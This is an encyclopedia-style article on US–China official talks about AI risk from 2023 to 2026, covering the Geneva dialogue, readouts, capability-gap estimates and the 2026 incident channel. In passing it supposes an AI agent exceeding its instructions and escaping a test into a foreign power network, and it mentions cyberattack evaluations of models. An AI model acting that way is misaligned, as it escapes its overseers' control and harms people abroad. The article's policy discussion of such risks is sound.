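# United States–China talks and agreements on AI risk

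## How governments talk and what their agreements bind them to

The US and Chinese governments have held official talks about the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2023. The meetings have been few and the results short: a 2024 statement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a September 2026 decision to set up a regular dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents, and an unwritten 2026 understanding on military AI. None of these is legally binding.

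Although they are rivals, the United States and China have reason to discuss AI risk because an accident or misuse of AI in one country can cause harm in the other. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers or networks with little human direction, may exceed its instructions and break into machines abroad without anyone in either government ordering it. Misuse is especially hard to contain with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify them. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable models, a developer that has released its weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can strip out the safeguards. A criminal group could take a model from one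 country and use it against both countries.

Diplomats' older worry is that governments will misread each other. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American test and got into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing would have to guess, perhaps within hours, whether it was an accident or an attack, and Washington would face the same problem if the agent were Chinese. Misjudgments also build up slowly, for instance when a government believes a rival is much further ahead in AI than it is.

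### Who meets whom

Leaders' summits are the most visible contact between the two governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and at the White House in September, as CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) records, and both governments expect another meeting at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. A summit lasts a day or two, and staff settle most of its language beforehand. The summit adds authority, because a leader can order ministries to do things they would never offer on their own.

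Between summits, talks continue between the US secretary of state and China's foreign minister, and between the Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier. At a lower level, officials meet with technical specialists in working-level dialogues. These officials can promise little, but they have time to find out what the other side means by a particular word. The first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, was a working-level meeting.

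The two countries have a longer record of standing bodies in economic diplomacy. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the Strategic and Economic Dialogue and the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade with the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment that came out of the May 2026 summit. The older bodies tried to manage a broad relationship, while she judges the new boards to be narrower, meant to keep trade disputes from turning into crises. She still thinks a standing body is more useful than a list of purchases, because a buyer can delay or quietly revise an order, while a standing body gives both sides a place to resume talks. The same reasoning favours a regular AI dialogue over a one-off statement. That dialogue would have to be separate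 from the Board of Trade, which on Liu's reading covers "non-sensitive goods" and excludes AI, advanced chips and export controls.

Experts from both countries also meet unofficially. Diplomats call these meetings Track 2, or Track 1.5 when officials attend in a private capacity. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held meetings on AI and national security since 2019, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. Participants cannot commit their governments, so they can try out ideas that an official could not risk raising. A statement from such a meeting is therefore evidence of what experts in both countries can accept, but not of government policy.

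### The ladder of commitments

When officials do settle something, they can record it in several forms.

| Form | Who can make it | Who can undo it | Does it bind in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral understanding | Leaders or ministers, in conversation | Either side, by dropping or denying it | Almost never |
| Separate readouts | Each government, writing its own account | Either government, by changing its policy | No |
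| Joint statement | Leaders or ministers who approve a single text | Either government | Normally not |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually ministries or agencies | Either party, often after a notice period | Depends on the wording; often not |
| Executive agreement | The US president, or officials acting for him; on the Chinese side the State Council (the cabinet) or a ministry | Either government, under the terms for withdrawal | Yes, in international law |
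| Treaty | The US president with the consent of two thirds of the senators present; in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies | In US practice, the president; in China, the body that approved it | Yes |

To decide whether a document is legally binding, lawyers look for an intention to be bound, which the title alone does not establish. Drafters signal that intention through verbs. "Shall" and "undertakes" suggest an obligation, while "intends to" and "should" suggest there is none. Spoken statements can also be binding in principle. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish envoy. But such cases are rare, and a government that has avoided writing something down has usually done so to avoid committing itself.

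The United States and China stated their 2024 nuclear commitment in separate readouts with closely matching wording, which is one of the less binding forms of agreement. The 2026 military understanding takes the least binding form.

An agreement's legal status is a poor guide to how long it lasts. The United States and China built their relations on three joint communiqués, issued in 1972, 1979 and 1982. The United States regards them as statements of policy, and the State Department's legal adviser told a Senate subcommittee in 1982 that the third created no obligations under international law. Both governments still cite them. The US defence treaty with Taiwan, by contrast, had the Senate's consent, but President Carter ended it on a year's notice when he recognised Beijing. Senators sued, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the case. Presidents have since left other treaties on their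 own authority.

A political commitment is a promise by leaders or governments that is not legally binding. A treaty on AI would probably be little easier to enforce, because neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The likely response to a breach of either is a diplomatic protest. A binding agreement does add precision, a formal procedure for withdrawal and some domestic scrutiny. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress as well as binding ones, but Congress exempted those that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies conclude under their own authorities. A memorandum on AI between the two militaries could fall within that exemption.

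### Agreements that limit nothing

An agreement's form is separate from what it requires of the parties. Arms control, in the usual sense, caps or bans something. A risk-reduction agreement leaves both sides free to build what they like but is meant to lower the chance of accident, misreading or escalation. It relies mostly on confidence-building measures, which are steps that make one side's intentions clearer to the other, such as giving notice before a test or exchanging information about a doctrine. With AI, one government might warn the other that an agent had escaped from a developer's control, or the two might explain to each other which military decisions they reserve for people.

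Such measures appeal to rivals because they are easy to check. Policing a cap on AI training would require inspectors to have access to data centres and chips, while confirming that a warning arrived only requires checking the recipient's messages. But without inspections, nothing forces the sender to be honest or prompt, and a government that distrusts the channel may treat a true warning as a trick. These measures also do nothing about risks that both sides understand and choose to take.

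### How to read a readout

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. The other side does not approve it, so a careful reader compares the two governments' accounts, as Liu did for the May 2026 summit.

Both governments announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they interpreted the phrase differently. The White House fact sheet tied it to "fairness and reciprocity" and presented it alongside commercial results. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave it a broader meaning that included competition within "proper limits", respect for China's "core interests" and the three joint communiqués as the foundation. Liu observes that in Washington "strategic stability" often implies reducing risk between rival powers, while Beijing also wants the United States to stop defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition.

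Some points appear in only one government's account of the meeting. In the Chinese account, Xi called Taiwan the "most important issue" between the countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict, but the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. The fact sheet included rare earths, metals that much advanced manufacturing depends on and whose export China restricts, while Beijing's main readout left them out. Both governments reported on Iran, but the White House announced agreement that Tehran cannot have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese statement focused on dialogue and a ceasefire. A point in only one readout is that government's claim about the meeting. It may well be true, and the other government may have had its own reasons for omitting it, but one readout alone does not establish that the two governments agreed.

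Numbers and verbs also help readers judge what was agreed. The White House reported Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion in farm products a year through 2028 and an initial order of 200 Boeing aircraft. According to Reuters, as cited by Liu, China's Commerce Ministry gave no dates, sums or quantities for many of the deals and said that the main results had yet to be finalised. "Agreed" and "affirmed" indicate a common position, "discussed" indicates a topic, and "raised" means only that one side spoke. Some of the contrast Liu found also comes from the type of document, because a fact sheet is meant to advertise results and a foreign minister's briefing is meant to state a position.

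The two sides also use different names for the September 2026 dialogue. The American name is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese name is the China–US AI Dialogue.

### Who can own the AI file

On the American side:

- The White House sets the president's line for a summit, and the National Security Council staff coordinate the departments.
- The State Department runs the diplomacy, and its lawyers judge whether a text amounts to a binding agreement.
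- The Treasury supplies the secretary who has led the economic talks with China since 2025.
- The Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls on chips and houses the government's centre for testing AI models.
- The Defense Department handles military AI and the crisis lines to the Chinese armed forces.

On the Chinese side:

- The Foreign Ministry conducts most diplomatic talks and publishes the readouts.
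- The Commerce Ministry negotiates on trade and administers China's own export controls, rare earths included.
- A vice-premier outranks the ministers and can make their ministries cooperate; He Lifeng has sat opposite the Treasury secretary in the trade talks.
- Party organs set the policy that ministries carry out, among them the Central Foreign Affairs Commission and, for the armed forces, the Central Military Commission.

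The talks depend partly on which officials lead them. If the Treasury secretary and a vice-premier are in charge, AI will be closely tied to tariffs and chips, and each side will be tempted to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Diplomats can keep AI separate from trade, but they have less power over companies and laboratories, and neither they nor the economic officials command the military.

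### How far apart the models are

The gap between the two countries' frontier models, the most capable at a given time, affects what each side thinks it would give up in any agreement. Estimates from 2026 put China several months behind, but they vary, partly because they measure different things.

The broadest estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025 and scored 145.3. American developers had passed that level in April with OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8, so the lag was five months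 at release. Under this method, the lag grows every day until a better Chinese model appears. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked just before a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4 in May 2024.

Newer figures mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. This is a rough proxy for the gap between the two countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American ones are closed, but a Chinese company can also keep its best model closed. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, compared models directly and found a somewhat longer lag. It judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be similar overall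 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two American models much newer than GPT-5.2.

In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 only on cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer exercises in simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. The published estimate of the lag is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. AISI treats the network exercises as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later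 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, covers the successor model GLM-5.3 and is also limited to cyber skills.

Press reports have made the gap between US and Chinese models look both smaller and larger. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that top Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure compares scores on one test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model had 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4. It doesn't measure the lag in time, and two models near the top of a test can score alike while differing more on harder work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that the lag could grow to nine months, as Washington cuts off access to rented chips and American companies make it harder to train rival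 models on their models' output, a practice known as distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection, and the article treats Epoch's cyber figure as though it described intelligence in general.

All the estimates of time count from public release, which biases them toward a smaller American lead, because American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* added two months to the American lead to correct for this, a figure that is the author's personal estimate. The same article cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the American advantage in computing power, roughly sixteenfold between the top laboratories, should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation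 closes about half of that lead. If that is right, the present gap depends heavily on how much Chinese developers can keep learning from American models, and it could widen even if they become no less skilled.

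## From the Woodside summit to the Geneva meeting, 2023–2024

The United States and China opened their first official channel on AI when Chinese models were furthest behind American ones. It produced one formal round of talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems, nearly all of which came from American companies, while the Chinese wanted to discuss the restrictions that made it harder for them to catch up.

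### The summit at Woodside

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks on 15 November 2023, at an estate in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed that their governments should hold talks to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. Biden presented the agreements at a news conference that evening. *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* (Chalfant, 2023) also described the AI talks as expert discussions of safety and risk.

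The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), also records an agreement to hold government talks on AI, but it does not connect AI with risk or safety. Xi named AI and climate change as emerging areas for cooperation. Later in the text, he condemned American export controls, investment screening and sanctions as an attempt to contain China by stifling its technology. The two governments had thus announced the same talks with different subjects, and a Chinese official who raised chips in those talks could fairly claim to be following Xi.

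The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at Woodside about an emergency AI hotline between Washington and Beijing. Neither government mentioned such a hotline in 2023.

Press coverage had led some readers to expect much more from the summit. Four days earlier, Patrick, Magnier and Wang had reported in the South China Morning Post article *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, citing unnamed sources, that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, an issue of his newsletter on China, that such a pledge would shock him. He had heard instead about a possible working group on AI, which Beijing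 also wanted to use to complain about technology controls.

Bishop correctly predicted both the lack of a pledge and the complaints that followed. The newspaper report may still have reflected a real American aim. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). After the summit, Asia Times found no clear sign in the official statements that a joint declaration was near.

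### Six months of preparation

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, handled most of the groundwork. They had met in Vienna in May 2023 (White House, *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official*, 2023) and in Malta that September, when the two governments were trying to restore contacts after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. In January 2024 they met in Bangkok and agreed to hold a first round of AI talks in the spring. Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed the plan in Beijing in late April.

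The other Woodside agreements had moved faster. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), the two countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December, lower-ranking officers met in January, and talks on fentanyl were under way before the AI delegations first met. Military and police officials could revive earlier contacts, whereas the AI officials first had to decide what their talks would cover.

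Researchers in both countries suggested what the talks should cover. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a Tsinghua University article that CSIS published in translation, Chinese researchers saw some consensus on basic principles for military AI. They expected more from other subjects, such as the social problems AI causes and its use against crime and terrorism. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* advised the governments to choose a few concrete problems they could solve, or risk creating another place for a "ritual airing of grievances".

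The agreed agenda was broad. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), American officials said they had limited the talks to risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and sought an exchange of views rather than a particular result. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese Foreign Ministry said both sides had agreed on three subjects: the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", which let either government raise whatever it liked.

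Before the meeting, a senior US official quoted in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on frontier AI. The official said that American technology protection policies, including the chip controls, were "not up for negotiation". The official also said that China's rapid use of AI in its armed forces and security services often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that the talks would let Washington raise this directly with Beijing. Asked whether nuclear weapons would take priority, the official declined to prejudge the discussion.

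### The meeting of 14 May 2024

The delegations met behind closed doors in Geneva for one day. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra ran technology and national security policy on the National Security Council staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. On the same day, the White House announced higher tariffs on a range of Chinese goods, including semiconductors.

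The White House published its account of the talks as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). China's Foreign Ministry posted its own on social media, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
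| Main subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, measures to support economic and social development |
| Principles | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, so that all countries can benefit | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Continue to build a global consensus on safe AI | Give the United Nations the leading role |
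| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| What comes next | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides reaffirmed that they would carry out what the leaders had agreed |

The two governments' principles are similar enough that either could have signed the other's. But neither readout mentions a specific danger, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control, and neither gives a date for another meeting. The White House also did not specify what misuse it meant. The Chinese complaint is easier to interpret. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese representatives sought to reverse the tightening American limits on transfers of advanced technology.

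Whether that complaint was out of order depends partly on how the agenda is translated. The Geopolitechs version gives the third item as "other issues of mutual concern", which suggests problems that both sides had agreed to treat as shared. *China and US take measures to raise awareness on AI governance* (Zhang, 2024) gives the Foreign Ministry's wording as "other issues of their own concern", which matches the announcement from the day before. On that reading, each side had reserved time for its own grievances and used it.

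American participants remember the day as a disappointment. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic, almost theoretical worry before turning the conversation to export controls. Center told NPR, in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), that the Americans took the leaders' mandate seriously while the Chinese, though courteous and professional, sought geopolitical advantage.

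These accounts agree with one another and with the complaint in the Chinese readout, so there is little reason to doubt that export controls took up much of the Chinese side's attention. Center's contrast between the two delegations is less well supported, because his own government had told reporters it would use the meeting to protest against Chinese conduct and had refused beforehand to negotiate over the subject Beijing cared about most. All these witnesses are also American, and the Chinese readout does not indicate how Yang's delegation judged the American presentation.

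### What the delegations could discuss

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch between technical experts from Washington and political and foreign-policy officials from Beijing, which is one explanation for the poor conversation.

The published lists of agencies support this only in part. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from six bodies: the Foreign Ministry, the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Several of these deal with AI directly. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, had led the drafting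 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Chhabra and Center, whatever their expertise, were also policy officials.

The difference was clearer between the heads of the delegations. Chhabra and Center worked only on technology, and Chhabra had helped design the chip controls. Yang's department manages relations with the United States in general, so for him AI was one of many disputes, such as Taiwan and tariffs. An official in that position tends to consider how a proposal would affect the relationship before considering whether it would make a model safer.

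With these people in the room, the governments could compare how they regulated AI companies, but they could not easily have worked out a shared test for dangerous abilities. The US Commerce Department had only just set up an institute to test advanced models, and China had no national counterpart until 2025. Chinese officials had no body of test results from their own government to help them check any American claims about loss of control.

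Military questions were even harder to address, since neither list of participants includes the Pentagon or the Chinese armed forces. The delegations could have explained their governments' general positions on weapons, but they had no authority to commit their armed forces. The Brookings article describes the meeting as focused on military applications of AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the two readouts, which mention none.

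On chips, by contrast, the department that writes the American export controls was present but had nothing to offer. Yang could state Beijing's objection, and his superiors could read in the Chinese summary that he had done so, but no American answer could have satisfied him.

### Why no second round took place

The two governments continued to discuss AI after Geneva. In late August 2024 Sullivan went to Beijing, the first visit by an American national security adviser in eight years, and met Wang, Xi and a senior general. He and Wang discussed AI safety, among other subjects. According to the Chinese account of their talks, the two sides would hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". No date followed, and the second round had not taken place when Biden left office on 20 January 2025. In May 2026 Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*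 still described Geneva as the only official AI dialogue the two countries had held.

Sullivan attributes the trouble to how Chinese officials saw the subject. He told the Los Angeles Times that they tend to regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that talk of misaligned or uncontrollable AI seemed abstract to them because China was focused on using AI across its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that the indifference was real. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he thinks China trails at the frontier because it lacks computing power, not by choice.

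If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger might have changed the Chinese position in a second round. Remler's account implies that another day of presentations would have made no difference, because Chinese officials understood the argument well enough and had decided that chips mattered more. Neither man offers evidence from inside the Chinese government.

The two governments never set a date for a second round of AI talks, though both said they were still considering one, and distrust alone does not explain why. Political crises have often ended such contacts. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a survey of the problem by Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In July 2024, Beijing also suspended talks on nuclear arms control over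 American weapons sales to Taiwan. But it announced no such suspension of the AI dialogue, and a month later it was promising a second round.

The American political calendar probably did more damage. Biden ended his re-election campaign in July, and by the time Sullivan reached Beijing, the administration had less than five months left. A Chinese ministry had little reason to make concessions to officials who were about to leave, especially as Donald Trump might discard whatever they agreed. The Singapore-based think tank RSIS (2024) had warned in the week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. Washington tightened its chip rules again in December, so a winter meeting would have faced the same dispute as the one in May.

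Kimmel writes that the governments also set up a working group in 2024 on the narrower subject of nuclear command and control, which took the most promising topic out of the general dialogue. For officials with a few months left, working on one sentence that both presidents could approve was a better use of time than another exchange of views.

The period after January 2025 is easier to explain. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested.

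### What the channel produced

The two governments issued separate readouts of the Geneva meeting and no joint statement. The closest thing to a common finding is the Chinese readout's statement that both sides recognised AI as bringing opportunities as well as risks. Neither readout reports a shared definition, an emergency contact point or a schedule. Sun (2026), a Tsinghua scholar, gives a more favourable assessment in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, crediting the meeting with making AI a standing item in talks between the governments. AI did keep coming up on the leaders' and foreign ministers' agendas, but the dialogue itself met only once.

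Two other results from 2024 had less to do with the Geneva meeting than their dates suggest. Each country backed the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations, but the American resolution passed in March, before the Geneva meeting. In November, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House readout, they also reviewed work done since Woodside in several areas, including AI risks. Sullivan described the nuclear statement as "a breaking of the seal", the first proof that the two governments could agree on anything about AI.

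## Talks under the second Trump administration, 2025–2026

The second Trump administration let Biden's AI dialogue with China lapse and held no dedicated talks on AI for about twenty months. Talks resumed in September 2026 under the two countries' trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who had been negotiating tariffs since the spring of 2025 and added AI to their agenda. Trump and Xi endorsed the result later that week.

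### A year of trade talks

American and Chinese officials met often in 2025, almost always to discuss trade. Between May and October their negotiators held five rounds of talks, in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, to contain a tariff war that had begun soon after Trump took office. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *Bessent Hails 'Constructive' Call With Chinese Vice Premier* (2025) that the United States cut tariffs and China agreed to suspend its retaliatory port fees and controls on rare earth exports. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, along with telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease, but neither government announced any talks on AI.

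On 5 December, He Lifeng held a follow-up video call with Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. They discussed how to carry out what the leaders had agreed in Busan and the negotiators in Kuala Lumpur. Neither the Chinese summary, People's Daily's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025), nor Bessent's post about the call mentions AI.

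The trade talks still mattered for AI because they left the two governments with a working channel. Each president had a lead negotiator whom the other side knew, and the two negotiators spoke regularly, while the diplomats had no comparable channel.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Economic officials also prepared much of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent and He met near Seoul a few days beforehand, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create the Board of Trade.

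It is harder to establish what they agreed on AI. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, published in the South China Morning Post in July, Chow (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed at the summit to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. The White House fact sheet promoted the commercial results, but it is uncertain whether it mentioned AI. The agreement was probably loose, since no round followed over the summer and Bessent was still describing the dialogue in September as something the two sides were setting up. The leaders seem to have approved the idea in May without settling who would run the talks or when they would start.

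### Why the Treasury took the lead

By September the heads of several American AI companies were calling for coordination with China on safety standards. The Trump administration rejected their suggestion that the industry should slow down, but was willing to talk with China. *Scoop*, an Axios report of 16 September, quoted Bessent as open to discussing "shared risks" with Chinese officials that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

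ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, cites a senior American official who said it made sense for the Treasury to lead because Bessent and Greer were already the main officials in charge of China policy. Bessent had also become one of the administration's more prominent figures on AI. In June he was among the few cabinet members who joined Trump in a discussion with AI chief executives at the G7, and he had helped calm a quarrel between the White House and the AI company Anthropic that grew out of a dispute with the Pentagon. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, led the American discussions of AI at a G20 ministers' meeting in early September but did not lead the talks with China.

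So AI went to the Treasury because its officials already handled China, not necessarily because they knew the technology. On the Chinese side, the subject moved away from the Foreign Ministry, which had led the delegation to Geneva in 2024. The ministry still spoke publicly about AI. That same week, it called for AI to be open and to benefit everyone, and it warned against "spreading panic" in response to American executives who wanted to slow development.

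### New York, 20 September

Bessent and He met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan, joined by Greer and China's top trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. The session lasted about eight hours, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, and Bessent and He met alone for part of it. The agenda covered AI, trade, investment and rare earths.

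Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and to meet again. He wanted the dialogue to produce "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". He said the United States had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of national security incidents. Greer said American export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussion. Before the meeting, Bessent had said he expected it to cover both open-weight and closed models, and therefore the leading developers in both countries.

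Bessent's account of the notification mechanism changed quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted the next morning that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea. That same day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had already agreed to open a hotline for AI incidents, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). He also said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks. The Chinese government confirmed an incident channel by the end of the week, so Bessent was right or only slightly early. The channel's contents were still undecided, and a working group stayed in New York to continue the talks on Monday.

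### Why China called it the first AI dialogue

On 24 September a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, He Yadong, told reporters that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The qualifier matters because officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) includes it in both the text and the headline, but the Global Times headline omits it.

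The New York meeting was the eighth round of the trade consultations and the first to include AI. The earlier Geneva meeting was part of a different channel, and the Commerce Ministry was not among the six Chinese bodies that attended, so its spokesman had no particular reason to count it when reporting on the ministry's negotiations.

Both governments have since treated New York as the start of the series. Their September announcements refer to the "next" meeting of a dialogue they had only just agreed to establish. Bessent, in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), called it a "new dialogue". Presenting the talks as new may have suited an administration that had declined to continue Biden's, though neither government has given that as a reason. In practice, a separate process led by different people has replaced the promised second round of the Geneva dialogue.

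### The September summit and its two texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, his first in more than a decade. The two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to continue with the Board of Trade, which began operating that week. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

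The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) set out the fact sheet's terms on AI. China's version came out the next day in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), a dispatch from the state news agency.

| Clause | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" or "SI" | Artificial intelligence; no agreement on a name |
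| Forum | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Subject | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

Apart from the word for AI, the American and Chinese texts are much closer to each other than the two accounts of the Geneva meeting were. Both use the verb "agreed", describe the same two commitments and give roughly the same date. The Chinese text does not confirm the American claim that the two sides had agreed on a new word for AI, and uses the old word throughout.

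The clause on the dialogue's subject probably reflects some bargaining. Before the New York meeting, Bessent had spoken of shared risks, while China's readout from Geneva had said that AI brought opportunities as well as risks. The September wording, which mentions both "benefits" and "risks", is closer to China's readout and gives Chinese officials a basis for raising access to technology and economic development. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that, three days after the summit, China was presenting the dialogue as a way to advance AI, a description that does not mention risk.

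Both commitments require only communication. A government can satisfy the first by exchanging views once, and the clause on incidents leaves the main terms undefined. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

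The American deadline of "by November" allowed for a meeting in October, whereas the Chinese text specified November. Under either version, the two governments had committed to meet before December.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 18 and 19 November. Officials had hoped to have something on AI ready for the meeting. In late October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited sources who said the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome.

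According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. This US account was the most specific public description of the dialogue's work from either government.

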